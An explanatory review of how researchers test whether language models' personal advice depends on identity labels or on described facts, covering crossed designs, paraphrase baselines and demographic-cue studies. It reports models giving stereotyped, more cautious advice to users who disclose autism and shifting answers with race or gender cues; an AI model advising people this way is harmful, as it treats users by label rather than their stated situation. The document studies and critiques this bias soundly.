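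Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can still rely on familiar facts. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models tables of football data and told them to use only the tables. Each of 214 questions had two versions, one with real data and one with altered facts, such as a player's citizenship. When the answer was in a single row, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions. When it had to link tables, its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on the altered data. When it also had to work out which rows mattered, for instance by sorting transfers by date, the gap was 19 points.

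These gaps are net losses of 8 questions out of 79 and 14 out of 74, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 5 points on the hardest questions. But advice usually requires combining several facts, which is where GPT-5.4-Mini had the most trouble.

### Changing one fact in the description

An experimenter can also keep the label and change "The last party left me in bed for two days" to "The last party left me in a good mood for two days". If the advice changes, the model is using the description. This test can't show whether the model also uses the label, because the label is the same in both versions.

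CheckList includes a similar type of test, the *directional expectation test*, in which the tester predicts which way the output should move. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet to an airline should not make a sentiment classifier rate the tweet as more positive. Google's classifier rated tweets noticeably more positive after additions like this in 35% of cases.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the people who build a test should also edit its items by hand to make *contrast sets*. A contrast set consists of close variants of one item, usually with different right answers. For example, in a sentence about an astronaut's career, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and models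 scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. They also proposed a stricter score, *contrast consistency*, in which a model gets credit for a set only if it gets every item right.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, applied paired tests to practical advice, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Their main measure is *selectivity*, which is how much more often a model picks an action when the fact that calls for it is present than when it is absent:

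S = p(action | fact present) − p(action | fact absent)

A model that always responds correctly to the fact has a selectivity of 1, and one that ignores it has a selectivity of 0. The table gives invented figures for three models that advise people whether to decline an invitation. The fact in this example is that gatherings make the writer ill, and without it the right advice is to accept.

| Model | Says decline, fact present | Says decline, fact absent | Selectivity |
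|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| C | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |

If a test includes only people who get ill from gatherings, model A gets a perfect score because it tells everyone to decline. So we can't tell from its score whether it uses the fact that gatherings make them ill. Model C comes last, although it is the only model whose advice depends much on that fact.

The size of the distortion follows from the definition. Average accuracy over equal numbers of fact-present and fact-absent items is (1 + S) ÷ 2, which gives 50% for A, 52.5% for B and 85% for C. Accuracy on fact-present items exceeds this average by

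½ × (error rate when the fact is absent − error rate when the fact is present)

For model B, this is half the difference between 90 and 5, or 42.5 percentage points. For model C, it is zero, because the two kinds of error are equally common. Testing only fact-present items therefore overstates the performance of any model that is too cautious more often than it is careless.

Selectivity is also closely related to contrast consistency. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its selectivity equals the share of pairs it gets entirely right minus the share it gets entirely wrong.

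### Crossing labels with descriptions

The strongest design combines every label with every description, including combinations that conflict. Suppose that an experimenter puts each of four prompts to a model many times, and that the model advises declining the invitation at these invented rates:

| | Avoids gatherings | Enjoys gatherings |
|---|---|---|
| **Introvert** | 80% | 70% |
| **Extrovert** | 30% | 20% |

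Changing "extrovert" to "introvert" raises the rate from 30% to 80% for people who avoid gatherings, and from 20% to 70% for people who enjoy them. The label effect is 50 percentage points in both cases. Changing "enjoys" to "avoids" raises the rate by 10 points for both labels, so the description effect is 10 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the description effects for the two labels, which here is zero.

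A label-only model would show a label effect and no description effect, and a description-only model would show the opposite. A model that used neither would have the same rate in all four cells. None of these patterns fits the table, so the model uses both but gives the label much more weight. It tells 70% of introverts who enjoy gatherings to decline. This would be hard to defend, because the label "introvert" is relevant to an invitation mostly as a clue to whether someone enjoys gatherings, which the description already states.

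Simpler tests of the same model would be misleading. Comparing introverts who avoid gatherings with extroverts who enjoy them would show a 60-point difference, but not how much of it came from the label and how much from the description. Changing the fact for introverts alone would correctly show that the model uses the description, but would not reveal the much larger effect of the label. In a test that included only introverts who avoid gatherings, the model would be 80% accurate, although its selectivity is 0.10.

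In another invented case, the rates are 80% for both groups of introverts, 60% for extroverts who avoid gatherings and 20% for extroverts who enjoy them. The description effect is zero for introverts and 40 points for extroverts, so the interaction is −40 points. The average description effect, 20 points, doesn't show that the model uses descriptions only for extroverts.

An interaction can also come from the choice of scale alone, because equal changes in odds can be unequal changes in percentage points, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. An experimenter should check whether the interaction remains when effects are measured as changes in odds. In the first table above, the interaction is zero on both scales. Changing the description multiplies the odds of advice to decline by about 1.7 whichever label is used, and changing the label multiplies them by about 9.3 whichever description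 is used.

Detecting a small effect requires many replies. With 25 independent replies per cell, a description effect of 10 points is about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. With 100 per cell, it is about 2.3 times its standard error, which would be unusual if the true effect were zero.

Even precise averages don't show that the model weighs the label against the description in any single reply. Suppose it follows only the label in 50% of replies, only the description in 10%, and neither in the remaining 40%, where it recommends declining half the time. For introverts who avoid gatherings, the rate of recommending declining is then 50 + 10 + 20 = 80%. The other three cells come to 70%, 30% and 20%, as in the first table. An experimenter can detect whether the model uses different rules for different scenarios by repeating each scenario and examining its results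 separately. Li and colleagues do something similar when they classify each pair of prompts by the model's most common answer to each version. But if the model switches rules at random from one reply to the next, an experimenter cannot detect this from the rates alone.

### What failing a test shows about reasoning

A crossed test can show which information changes the advice. There is more disagreement about whether it also shows that a model can or cannot reason about a person's situation.

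Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, which is how well someone uses it on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may still fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers readily point out when a language model may have succeeded without competence, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having it.

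Researchers disagree about what letter puzzles show about language models. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 puzzles that used scrambled alphabets or alphabets made of symbols, with each alphabet written out in the prompt. On simple puzzles, people continued to do well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell argued that a system with robust abstract reasoning should do about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar alphabets. The models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, so they had understood the basic set-up.

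In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models were bad at counting rather than analogy. Solving these puzzles requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When the researchers let a January 2024 version of GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

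However, GPT-4 also usually wrote out its reasoning at length when it had code, whereas the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. Either the ability to count or the written reasoning could have helped, but in both cases the original test seems to have underestimated the model.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested newer models on the scrambled-alphabet puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the easier puzzles at its high reasoning setting and 89% at its low setting. At the high setting, it also solved 97% of the harder puzzles, which required skipping letters. GLM-5.3 solved 59% of the easier puzzles and 30% of the harder ones. People in the earlier study solved 51.5% of the harder set. So at least one newer model has largely overcome the failure, though not all have.

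Millière and Rathkopf list three things that can hide a model's competence: extra demands of the task, too little computation before answering, and interference from another process in the model. Interference is the most relevant to labels, because a strong association with the word "introvert" could override what the model inferred from the description. Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that more demanding tests of the same ability produced lower scores. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so extra demands are probably a weaker explanation for failures by the largest models.

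Katzir argued in 2023 that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes this argument but suggests that a model's competence could be the information in the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, and its performance could be what it does when prompted.

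The excuse is useful only if it can be tested, because otherwise it could explain any failure. A tester could adapt the comprehension check from Wu and colleagues to advice by asking the model, "Does this writer enjoy gatherings?" If the model answers correctly but still advises an introvert who enjoys gatherings to decline an invitation, it has understood the description and failed to use it. The tester can then let the model reason for longer and see whether its advice improves. If it does, better prompting may be enough, but users will get advice based on the label until someone changes the prompt.

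### What passing a test shows about reasoning

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model puts the boundary between answers in the wrong place, but they cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because no one can test every nearby case. The same limit applies to crossed tests of advice. For example, a model that advises everyone who "looked forward" to a party to go may have learned to associate that phrase with going. It would pass a test of whether it uses descriptions, even though it was relying on another surface cue.

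Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found right answers of this kind in coloured-grid puzzles. They asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve each puzzle and state the rule behind it. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude gave the right answer, but the rule it stated was to find the rarest colours, sort them by their arbitrary code numbers and take the second smallest.

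With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles at its medium reasoning setting, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. The models' stated rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. When the models saw pictures, the error ran the other way. Without coding tools, o3 solved only 6%, but many of the models' rules described the right idea. Accuracy therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas in one format and underestimated it in the other. (A stated rule is not proof of how a model reached its answer, although the rules matched the answers in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.)

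A model that succeeds at one task may also fail at a slightly different one. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at working out how a change would affect a computer program, but got fewer than half of the questions right when they first had to use the program's output to infer something hidden. Advice often requires this kind of inference, because users leave out facts that their descriptions imply.

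Millière and Rathkopf object to a different mistake, dismissing a model's method because it isn't human. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on new sums, but a model with a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. By this standard, a pattern that works widely enough could count as competence. Beger and colleagues put more weight on whether a model uses the concepts that people use, partly because people need to understand the model and work with it.

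On either view, a test of advice should express the same fact in many ways. For example, "I have found a babysitter and ironed a shirt" suggests that the writer wants to go to a party, but it contains none of the usual words for enthusiasm. A model that had learned to respond only to "looked forward" would miss this.

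## How much of a label effect is only a reaction to wording?

Replacing "introvert" with "extrovert" changes both the information about the writer and the *tokens* the model receives, which are the words and word fragments that make up a prompt. Adding "I am autistic" also makes the prompt a sentence longer. If the advice then changes, the cause may be the label's meaning or just the new wording. A paraphrase baseline helps tell these causes apart.

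### One edit, several changes

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe this problem using terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who studied tool use.) They call a label edit a *compound treatment* because it changes both the fact of interest and the words that express it.

An experimenter can change a patient's gender in a prompt by replacing "male" with "female", changing the pronouns or changing the name. If these edits affect the answer differently, there is no single "effect of gender" to measure. The assumption that all these edits have the same effect is called *treatment variation irrelevance*. Researchers who make only one kind of edit usually rely on this assumption without testing it.

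One way to test whether a label effect is only a reaction to wording is to phrase the same change in many ways and check whether the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead compare the effect of editing the prompt with the effect of a rewording that keeps its meaning, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

### A paraphrase as a placebo

The first experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The researchers kept only questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer, then swapped all the gendered words. After the swap, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions.

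This figure alone does not show that the model often diagnoses men and women differently, because the model also changed 14.1% of its answers when GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence in each question. The two results differ by about seven questions, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.27).

A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but would not be after correcting for all four tests in the experiment. Even if the difference is real, wording alone could account for about four fifths of the changed answers.

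A paraphrase used to test for wording effects has to change about as much of the text as the label edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. They therefore measured the share of tokens each label edit changed, and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. For one gender swap that changed a single token, the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

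### Changes that leave the answer the same

The flip rate doesn't count changes in probability that leave the model's top answer the same. Suppose a model gives "go to the party" a probability of 95%, and a label lowers this to 85%. The model still recommends going, so the flip rate doesn't count the change, although the probability of "stay home" has tripled from 5% to 15%.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities directly. If P is the set of probabilities before the edit, Q the set afterwards and M the average of the two, then

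JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, one adds up the following over all possible answers *k*:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(*k*) × log₂(P(*k*) ÷ M(*k*))

JSD is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. In the party example, M is 90% for going and 10% for staying home, and the JSD is 0.021. A drop from 55% to 45% has a smaller JSD, 0.007, but the flip rate would count only this drop because it flips the answer.

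Comparing randomly sampled replies does not solve the problem. Suppose a model advises staying home in 80% of its replies to introverts and 70% of its replies to extroverts. A random reply to an introvert and a random reply to an extrovert will disagree 38% of the time. Two replies to the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time for the introvert and 42% for the extrovert, or 37% on average. The label effect of 10 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only one point, from 37% to 38%. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical agents, gives the general rule that an effect on a choice between two actions adds only its square to the flip rate, here 0.1² = 0.01. An experimenter can measure the full effect by comparing the average rates, 80% and 70%.

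To test whether a label has more effect than wording, Yang and colleagues calculate a difference for each prompt:

D = JSD(original, label edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

A paired t-test then shows whether the average D is reliably above zero. Pairing helps because some prompts are so finely balanced that any edit changes the answer, which raises both terms of D. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues use a *bootstrap*. They draw 1,000 new samples from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and count how often the label edit no longer has the higher rate.

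In simulations, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. But calculating JSD requires the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Some companies don't provide these, and they aren't meaningful for free-form advice.

### Earlier findings, tested again

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models were more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. Models and medical students read patient cases and decided whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive resources such as a lab test. In edited versions of the cases, the researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added uncertain phrases ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ones ("wow", "really").

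Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models, and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five were for colourful language in the smaller model. That model's answers about managing at home flipped 17 percentage points more often with colourful language than with the paraphrase. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

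A weaker comparison would have given a different picture. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits only with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect. Twelve of those 14 were not significant against the paraphrase. (The two comparisons also used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.)

The way Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability also weakens the original conclusion. They used *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer before an edit helps predict the answer afterwards. A model that answers "yes" to every case has a mutual information of zero, even though its answers never change. The models in their study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources, so their low scores may partly reflect one-sided answers rather than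 unstable ones.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a strong effect. They swapped the patient's gender again, but this time asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase.

Their reanalysis of Q-Pain, a 2021 set of 50 cases about pain treatment, is less convincing. The original study found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, was more likely to deny treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, and the matched paraphrase also had a significant effect in four of those five. But two effects can both be significant even when one is much larger than the other. A more direct test supports their doubts. Changing a male patient from White to Black or Asian did not raise denials significantly more than a matched paraphrase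 did, either in GPT-2 Large or in two newer Qwen3 models.

Some label effects do survive the comparison. Yang and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They then swapped the gendered words and estimated the effect with a regression:

change in log-odds of "professor" = β × direction of swap + error

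The direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. For both models β was about −0.5, so changing a person's gender to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. This would lower the probability from 50% to 38% if a model were undecided, but the models were usually so confident that their answers hardly changed. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the answers than the paraphrase did.

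This result shows that a model can have a consistent gender bias that an audit of its answers would almost entirely miss. Because the task was classification, the result does not show that gender changes these models' advice.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a fairness benchmark, found another effect that wording did not explain. In one task, inserting "Black" before a mention of a person raised five models' average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.102, and inserting "White" raised it by 0.025. The placebo word "standing", inserted in the same position, lowered it by 0.008.

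### An effect of the same size can still be biased

A label and a paraphrase may change the answers by the same amount and still have different consequences. Suppose that calling someone an introvert raises the probability of "stay home" by 5 points on each of ten prompts, while a paraphrase raises it by 5 points on five of the prompts and lowers it by 5 points on the other five. The paraphrase has no effect on average, but the label makes the model consistently more likely to advise introverts to stay home.

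Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. With Llama 3.1 70B, changing the person from White to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.0 over 70 scenarios, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. Yet none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age was significant when compared with a matched paraphrase, either in this model or in the 8-billion-parameter one.

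The tests compared how much the answers changed but not in which direction, so the DiscrimEval result doesn't rule out a consistent racial effect. An average shift of 1.0 towards "yes" is hard to dismiss as a reaction to wording unless the paraphrases also pushed the model that way. *Instability Floors* recommends a signed test for overall direction, which Yang and colleagues used for the biographies.

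### What a null result leaves open

If a label has no significant effect beyond a paraphrase, the model may still be using the label. MedPerturb's 100 cases are too few to reveal a small effect. In the larger DeepSeek model, the share of answers that flipped was 1.4 percentage points higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase, which would be one or two answers in 100 cases.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly. A doctor might take a "fairly intense" ache a little more seriously than a "somewhat intense" one. If a model does too, the baseline includes some reasonable responses to meaning, and a label needs a larger effect to stand out.

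The baseline also depends on how the test items are reworded. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measured how much models' bias scores changed when the same 92 items were reworded. The typical change was 0.005 when Claude rewrote them, but 0.019 to 0.030 when software translated them into another language and back. A label effect of 0.015 would be three times the typical change from Claude's rewrites, but smaller than the typical change from translation.

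Some experimenters use a control that more closely resembles the label edit. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, replaced names with others from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". For the party question, a similar control would replace "introvert" with "introverted person".

A paraphrase baseline shows whether a label changes advice more than rewording does, but not whether the change is appropriate. If a diagnosis is the only personal information in a request, a large change in the advice may be appropriate. Audits of autism disclosure also raise the question of when such a change is appropriate. A label effect no larger than the baseline can still do harm. For example, a patient can be harmed if their diagnosis changes with the gender in the prompt, even if a synonym might have changed it too.

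### Four ways to signal the same group

Comparing a label with a paraphrase uses only one way of expressing the label. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) varied how the label was expressed. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone's conduct is legal. They chose questions for which the user's race and gender should not matter, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

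The prompts signalled that a user was Black or White, and in most cases male or female, through one of four cues:

- **Explicit statement:** a memory note describes the user as, for example, "a Black male".
- **Name:** a memory note gives a first name that is much more common in one group, such as Tyrone.
- **Conversation history:** the prompt begins with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group.
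- **Dialect:** the request itself is in African American Vernacular English, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". The comparison is the same request in standard English. This cue signals only race.

Of these, only the explicit statement is a label in the sense used here. For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then calculated how strongly the shifts from different cues correlated across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same questions in the same proportions.

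| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same group | 0.99 |
| Conversation histories from different collections, same group | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same group | 0.84 |
| Conversation histories and other cues, same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same group | 0.49 |
| All different kinds of cue, same group | 0.66 |
| Same cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |

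The main result, in the last two rows, is that changes in the models' answers depended more on how users revealed their race than on which race it was. The answers shifted in nearly the same pattern for Black and White users who revealed their race in the same way, but not for users of the same race who revealed it in different ways.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the compound-treatment problem. The names and explicit statements both appear in a memory note, which the baseline prompt lacks. If adding any note changes the answers, it will change them in similar ways for Black and White users. Testing a neutral note, such as one giving the user's time zone, would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the format.

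Treatment can also be unequal when the correlation is high. If a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user than to the corresponding White user, the correlation would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared average outcomes too. In eight of the nine model-task combinations, at least one cue clearly favoured Black users and another clearly favoured White users. An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time, and about that of the gender difference 23% of the time.

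### Is there a stable category behind the cues?

The reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model first infers that a user is Black and then adjusts its advice. If it did, each cue would move the advice in the same direction, although a weak cue might move it less.

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the user's race by asking them to guess it. When race was stated explicitly, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time and OLMo2 65% of the time. The models guessed correctly far less often from names and dialect, and less than 2% of the time from conversation histories. OLMo2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. The form of the language therefore seems to affect OLMo2's advice without the model recognising the user's race.

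The category still seems to matter when a model recognises it. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more to users it guessed were Black than to users it guessed were White, after adjustments for the cue and the text's reading difficulty. The race the cue was meant to signal made a difference of only about $240. An explicit label may therefore work largely through the category, while a name or dialect may work largely through other features of the text. However, a model's guess when asked is not direct evidence of what it uses when it gives advice. A label effect found with one cue may not apply to the group in general.

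In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues in seven models and found much higher correlations between the cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves rather than how the answers changed from a baseline. If some symptoms call for a doctor whoever has them, the answers will agree across cues for that reason alone.

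Weeber and colleagues also reached different conclusions about groups depending on which cue they used. They tested for significant differences between groups of users in 24 combinations of task and characteristic (age, gender or race). They found a difference in only one combination when the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation) gave the user's name, but in 20 when users stated the characteristic themselves. They suggest that models may treat such a statement as a request for personalised advice. If so, an audit that uses explicit labels would overestimate how differently a model treats users who never mention their group.

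### The topic of an earlier conversation

Models can barely infer a user's race from conversation histories, but these histories still change their advice. To find out why, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to real conversations and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

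Differences between demographic groups were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $360, while salaries for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the advice. Recommended salaries were higher for users who had talked about luxury travel and lower for those who had talked about budgets or looking for a job.

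Neplenbroek and colleagues then compared the recommendations for pairs of users. These are Gemma's average differences in salary:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group** | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| **Different groups** | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Discussing a different topic added $173 to $184 to the difference between two users, while belonging to a different group added $3 to $14. Groups still receive somewhat different advice because they discuss different topics. Younger people, for instance, more often talk about looking for a job.

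The models in this case used something closer to a description than a label, but that did not make their advice better, because an interest in luxury hotels is not a good reason to recommend a higher salary for the same job.

### When the label describes the model

A prompt can also label the model instead of the user. For example, researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as a native speaker of Korean, hoping to get the advice it would give in Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether the two kinds of advice are equivalent.

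The study used 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language advice forum. In the *persona* condition, a model answered in English as if it were a native speaker of one of 12 other languages. In the *native-language* condition, it received the question translated into one of those languages and answered in the same language. The eight models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. In one part of the study, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

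| Recommended action | Ordinary English | Persona | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Less direct approach | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

The persona moved the advice in the same direction as the language did, but only about a third as far for confrontation and a quarter as far for the less direct approach. With a persona, the models also used more words associated with warmth and belonging in their written advice, but gave less concrete guidance and focused less on the other person's feelings.

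Won and Hu tested whether wording could explain the difference by trying two other versions of the persona instruction with 100 questions and two models. The persona still produced more confrontation than the native language, though the size of the difference varied. The direction also stayed the same in all 12 languages when they kept only the questions whose translations were closest to the original. But changing the language alters much more text than adding a one-line persona, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from culture, language or the amount of text that changed.

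It also does not show which version is better. Won and Hu did not compare the advice with advice from real speakers, so the native-language answers cannot be treated as what Korean or Spanish speakers would recommend. The results do not apply directly to someone who tells a model, "I am a native Korean speaker," because that label describes the person who needs advice, while the persona sets the voice the model should adopt.

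## What changes when a user names a diagnosis or a group?

Language models often give different advice to someone who names a diagnosis or a group, even when the rest of the request stays the same. In an audit from January 2026, Wohn and colleagues found that models were much more likely to advise users against parties and new experiences if they said they were autistic. For some decisions, naming autism changed the advice more than describing the trait stereotypically attributed to autistic people.

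### How the autism audit worked

Wohn and colleagues took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each one, they wrote a dilemma in which the trait might change the decision. In the "obsessive" dilemma, for example, the user wonders whether to suggest a favourite film to friends or try something new.

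Six language models then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, which made 120 per stereotype. The same six models gave the advice: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. They had to choose one of two options and give a reason. Each dilemma appeared in four conditions:

- **Trait:** the user claims the stereotyped trait, in words such as "introverted", "shy" or "reserved".
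- **Opposite trait:** the user claims the reverse, in words such as "extroverted" or "outgoing".
- **Autism:** the user discloses autism, in one of five phrasings.
- **No disclosure:** the user gives only the dilemma.

Each model answered every dilemma ten times in each condition, which comes to about 345,000 replies in all. To compare two conditions, Wohn and colleagues calculated a gap:

gap = |P₁ − P₂| ÷ max(P₁, P₂)

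Here P₁ and P₂ are the shares of replies that recommend a given option in the two conditions. If a model recommends an option 5% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, the gap is 0.5.

### What disclosure changed

Claiming a trait instead of its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. This is mainly a check that the dilemmas worked as intended, because the instructions for writing the variations described which option would probably suit people with the trait and which would suit people without it.

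Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The trait test compares two opposite claims, whereas the autism test compares disclosing autism with not mentioning it, so this result doesn't show that the label was about half as powerful as the traits.

Four stereotypes accounted for 22 of the 36 significant effects: introverted, obsessive, dangerous and "aromantic" (uninterested in romance). The largest gap was for invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 892 of 1,200 replies (74%) when users disclosed autism and in 186 (15.5%) when they disclosed nothing. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. In the dilemmas about honesty, meanness and low intelligence, the gaps were 0.06 or less.

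The gap formula can be misleading when comparing models, because the result depends on which option one counts. In the "obsessive" dilemmas, autism disclosure raised DeepSeek's recommendations of the familiar favourite from 20% to 73%, a gap of 0.73, and Gemini's from 64% to 95%, a gap of 0.33. Counting recommendations to try something new instead reverses the order, with a gap of 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.86 for Gemini. The two effects are almost equal when measured in odds, because disclosure multiplied the odds of recommending the favourite by about 11 in both models.

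### Does "autistic" simply stand in for a trait?

A model might treat the word "autistic" as a clue that the user is introverted, and then give the advice it would give to any introvert. Wohn and colleagues tested this for each stereotype by correlating the change in advice due to the trait with the change due to the autism label across the 120 dilemmas. If the label simply stood in for the trait, the dilemmas in which the trait changed the advice most should also be those in which the label changed it most.

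The correlations were weak on average:

| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.01 |

Some individual correlations were much higher, such as 0.55 for Claude in the "introverted" dilemmas and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini in dilemmas about pushing a creative idea. Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the effect of disclosure, and that a general tendency towards caution may explain more.

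The low average correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. With ten replies per condition, chance can easily move the difference between two conditions by 20 percentage points in a single dilemma, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. The averages also include stereotypes for which disclosure had almost no effect, so the trait effect had little to correlate with.

The raw counts are more informative. The table pools them across the six models for the four stereotypes with the most consistent effects.

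| Advice | No disclosure | Autism | Trait | Opposite trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline an invitation | 35% | 74% | 55% | 19% |
| Choose a familiar favourite | 42% | 82% | 69% | 31% |
| Stay home instead of dating | 34% | 46% | 54% | 33% |
| Confront someone | 64% | 57% | 56% | 55% |

In the first row, the models advised 74% of autistic users to decline, but only 55% of users who called themselves introverted or something similar. If autism mattered only as a clue to introversion, the first figure should not be higher, because someone who is probably introverted should not be told to stay home more often than someone who definitely is. The label had at least as much effect as the trait in all six models for invitations, and more effect in all six for familiar favourites.

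The models may have associated autism with other reasons to decline, such as noise or exhaustion. In the original invitation dilemma, the user already feels drained, and a model might treat this as more important for an autistic person. Some of the trait words are also mild. "Reserved" is a weaker reason to skip a party than "antisocial", but the counts combine responses to both words.

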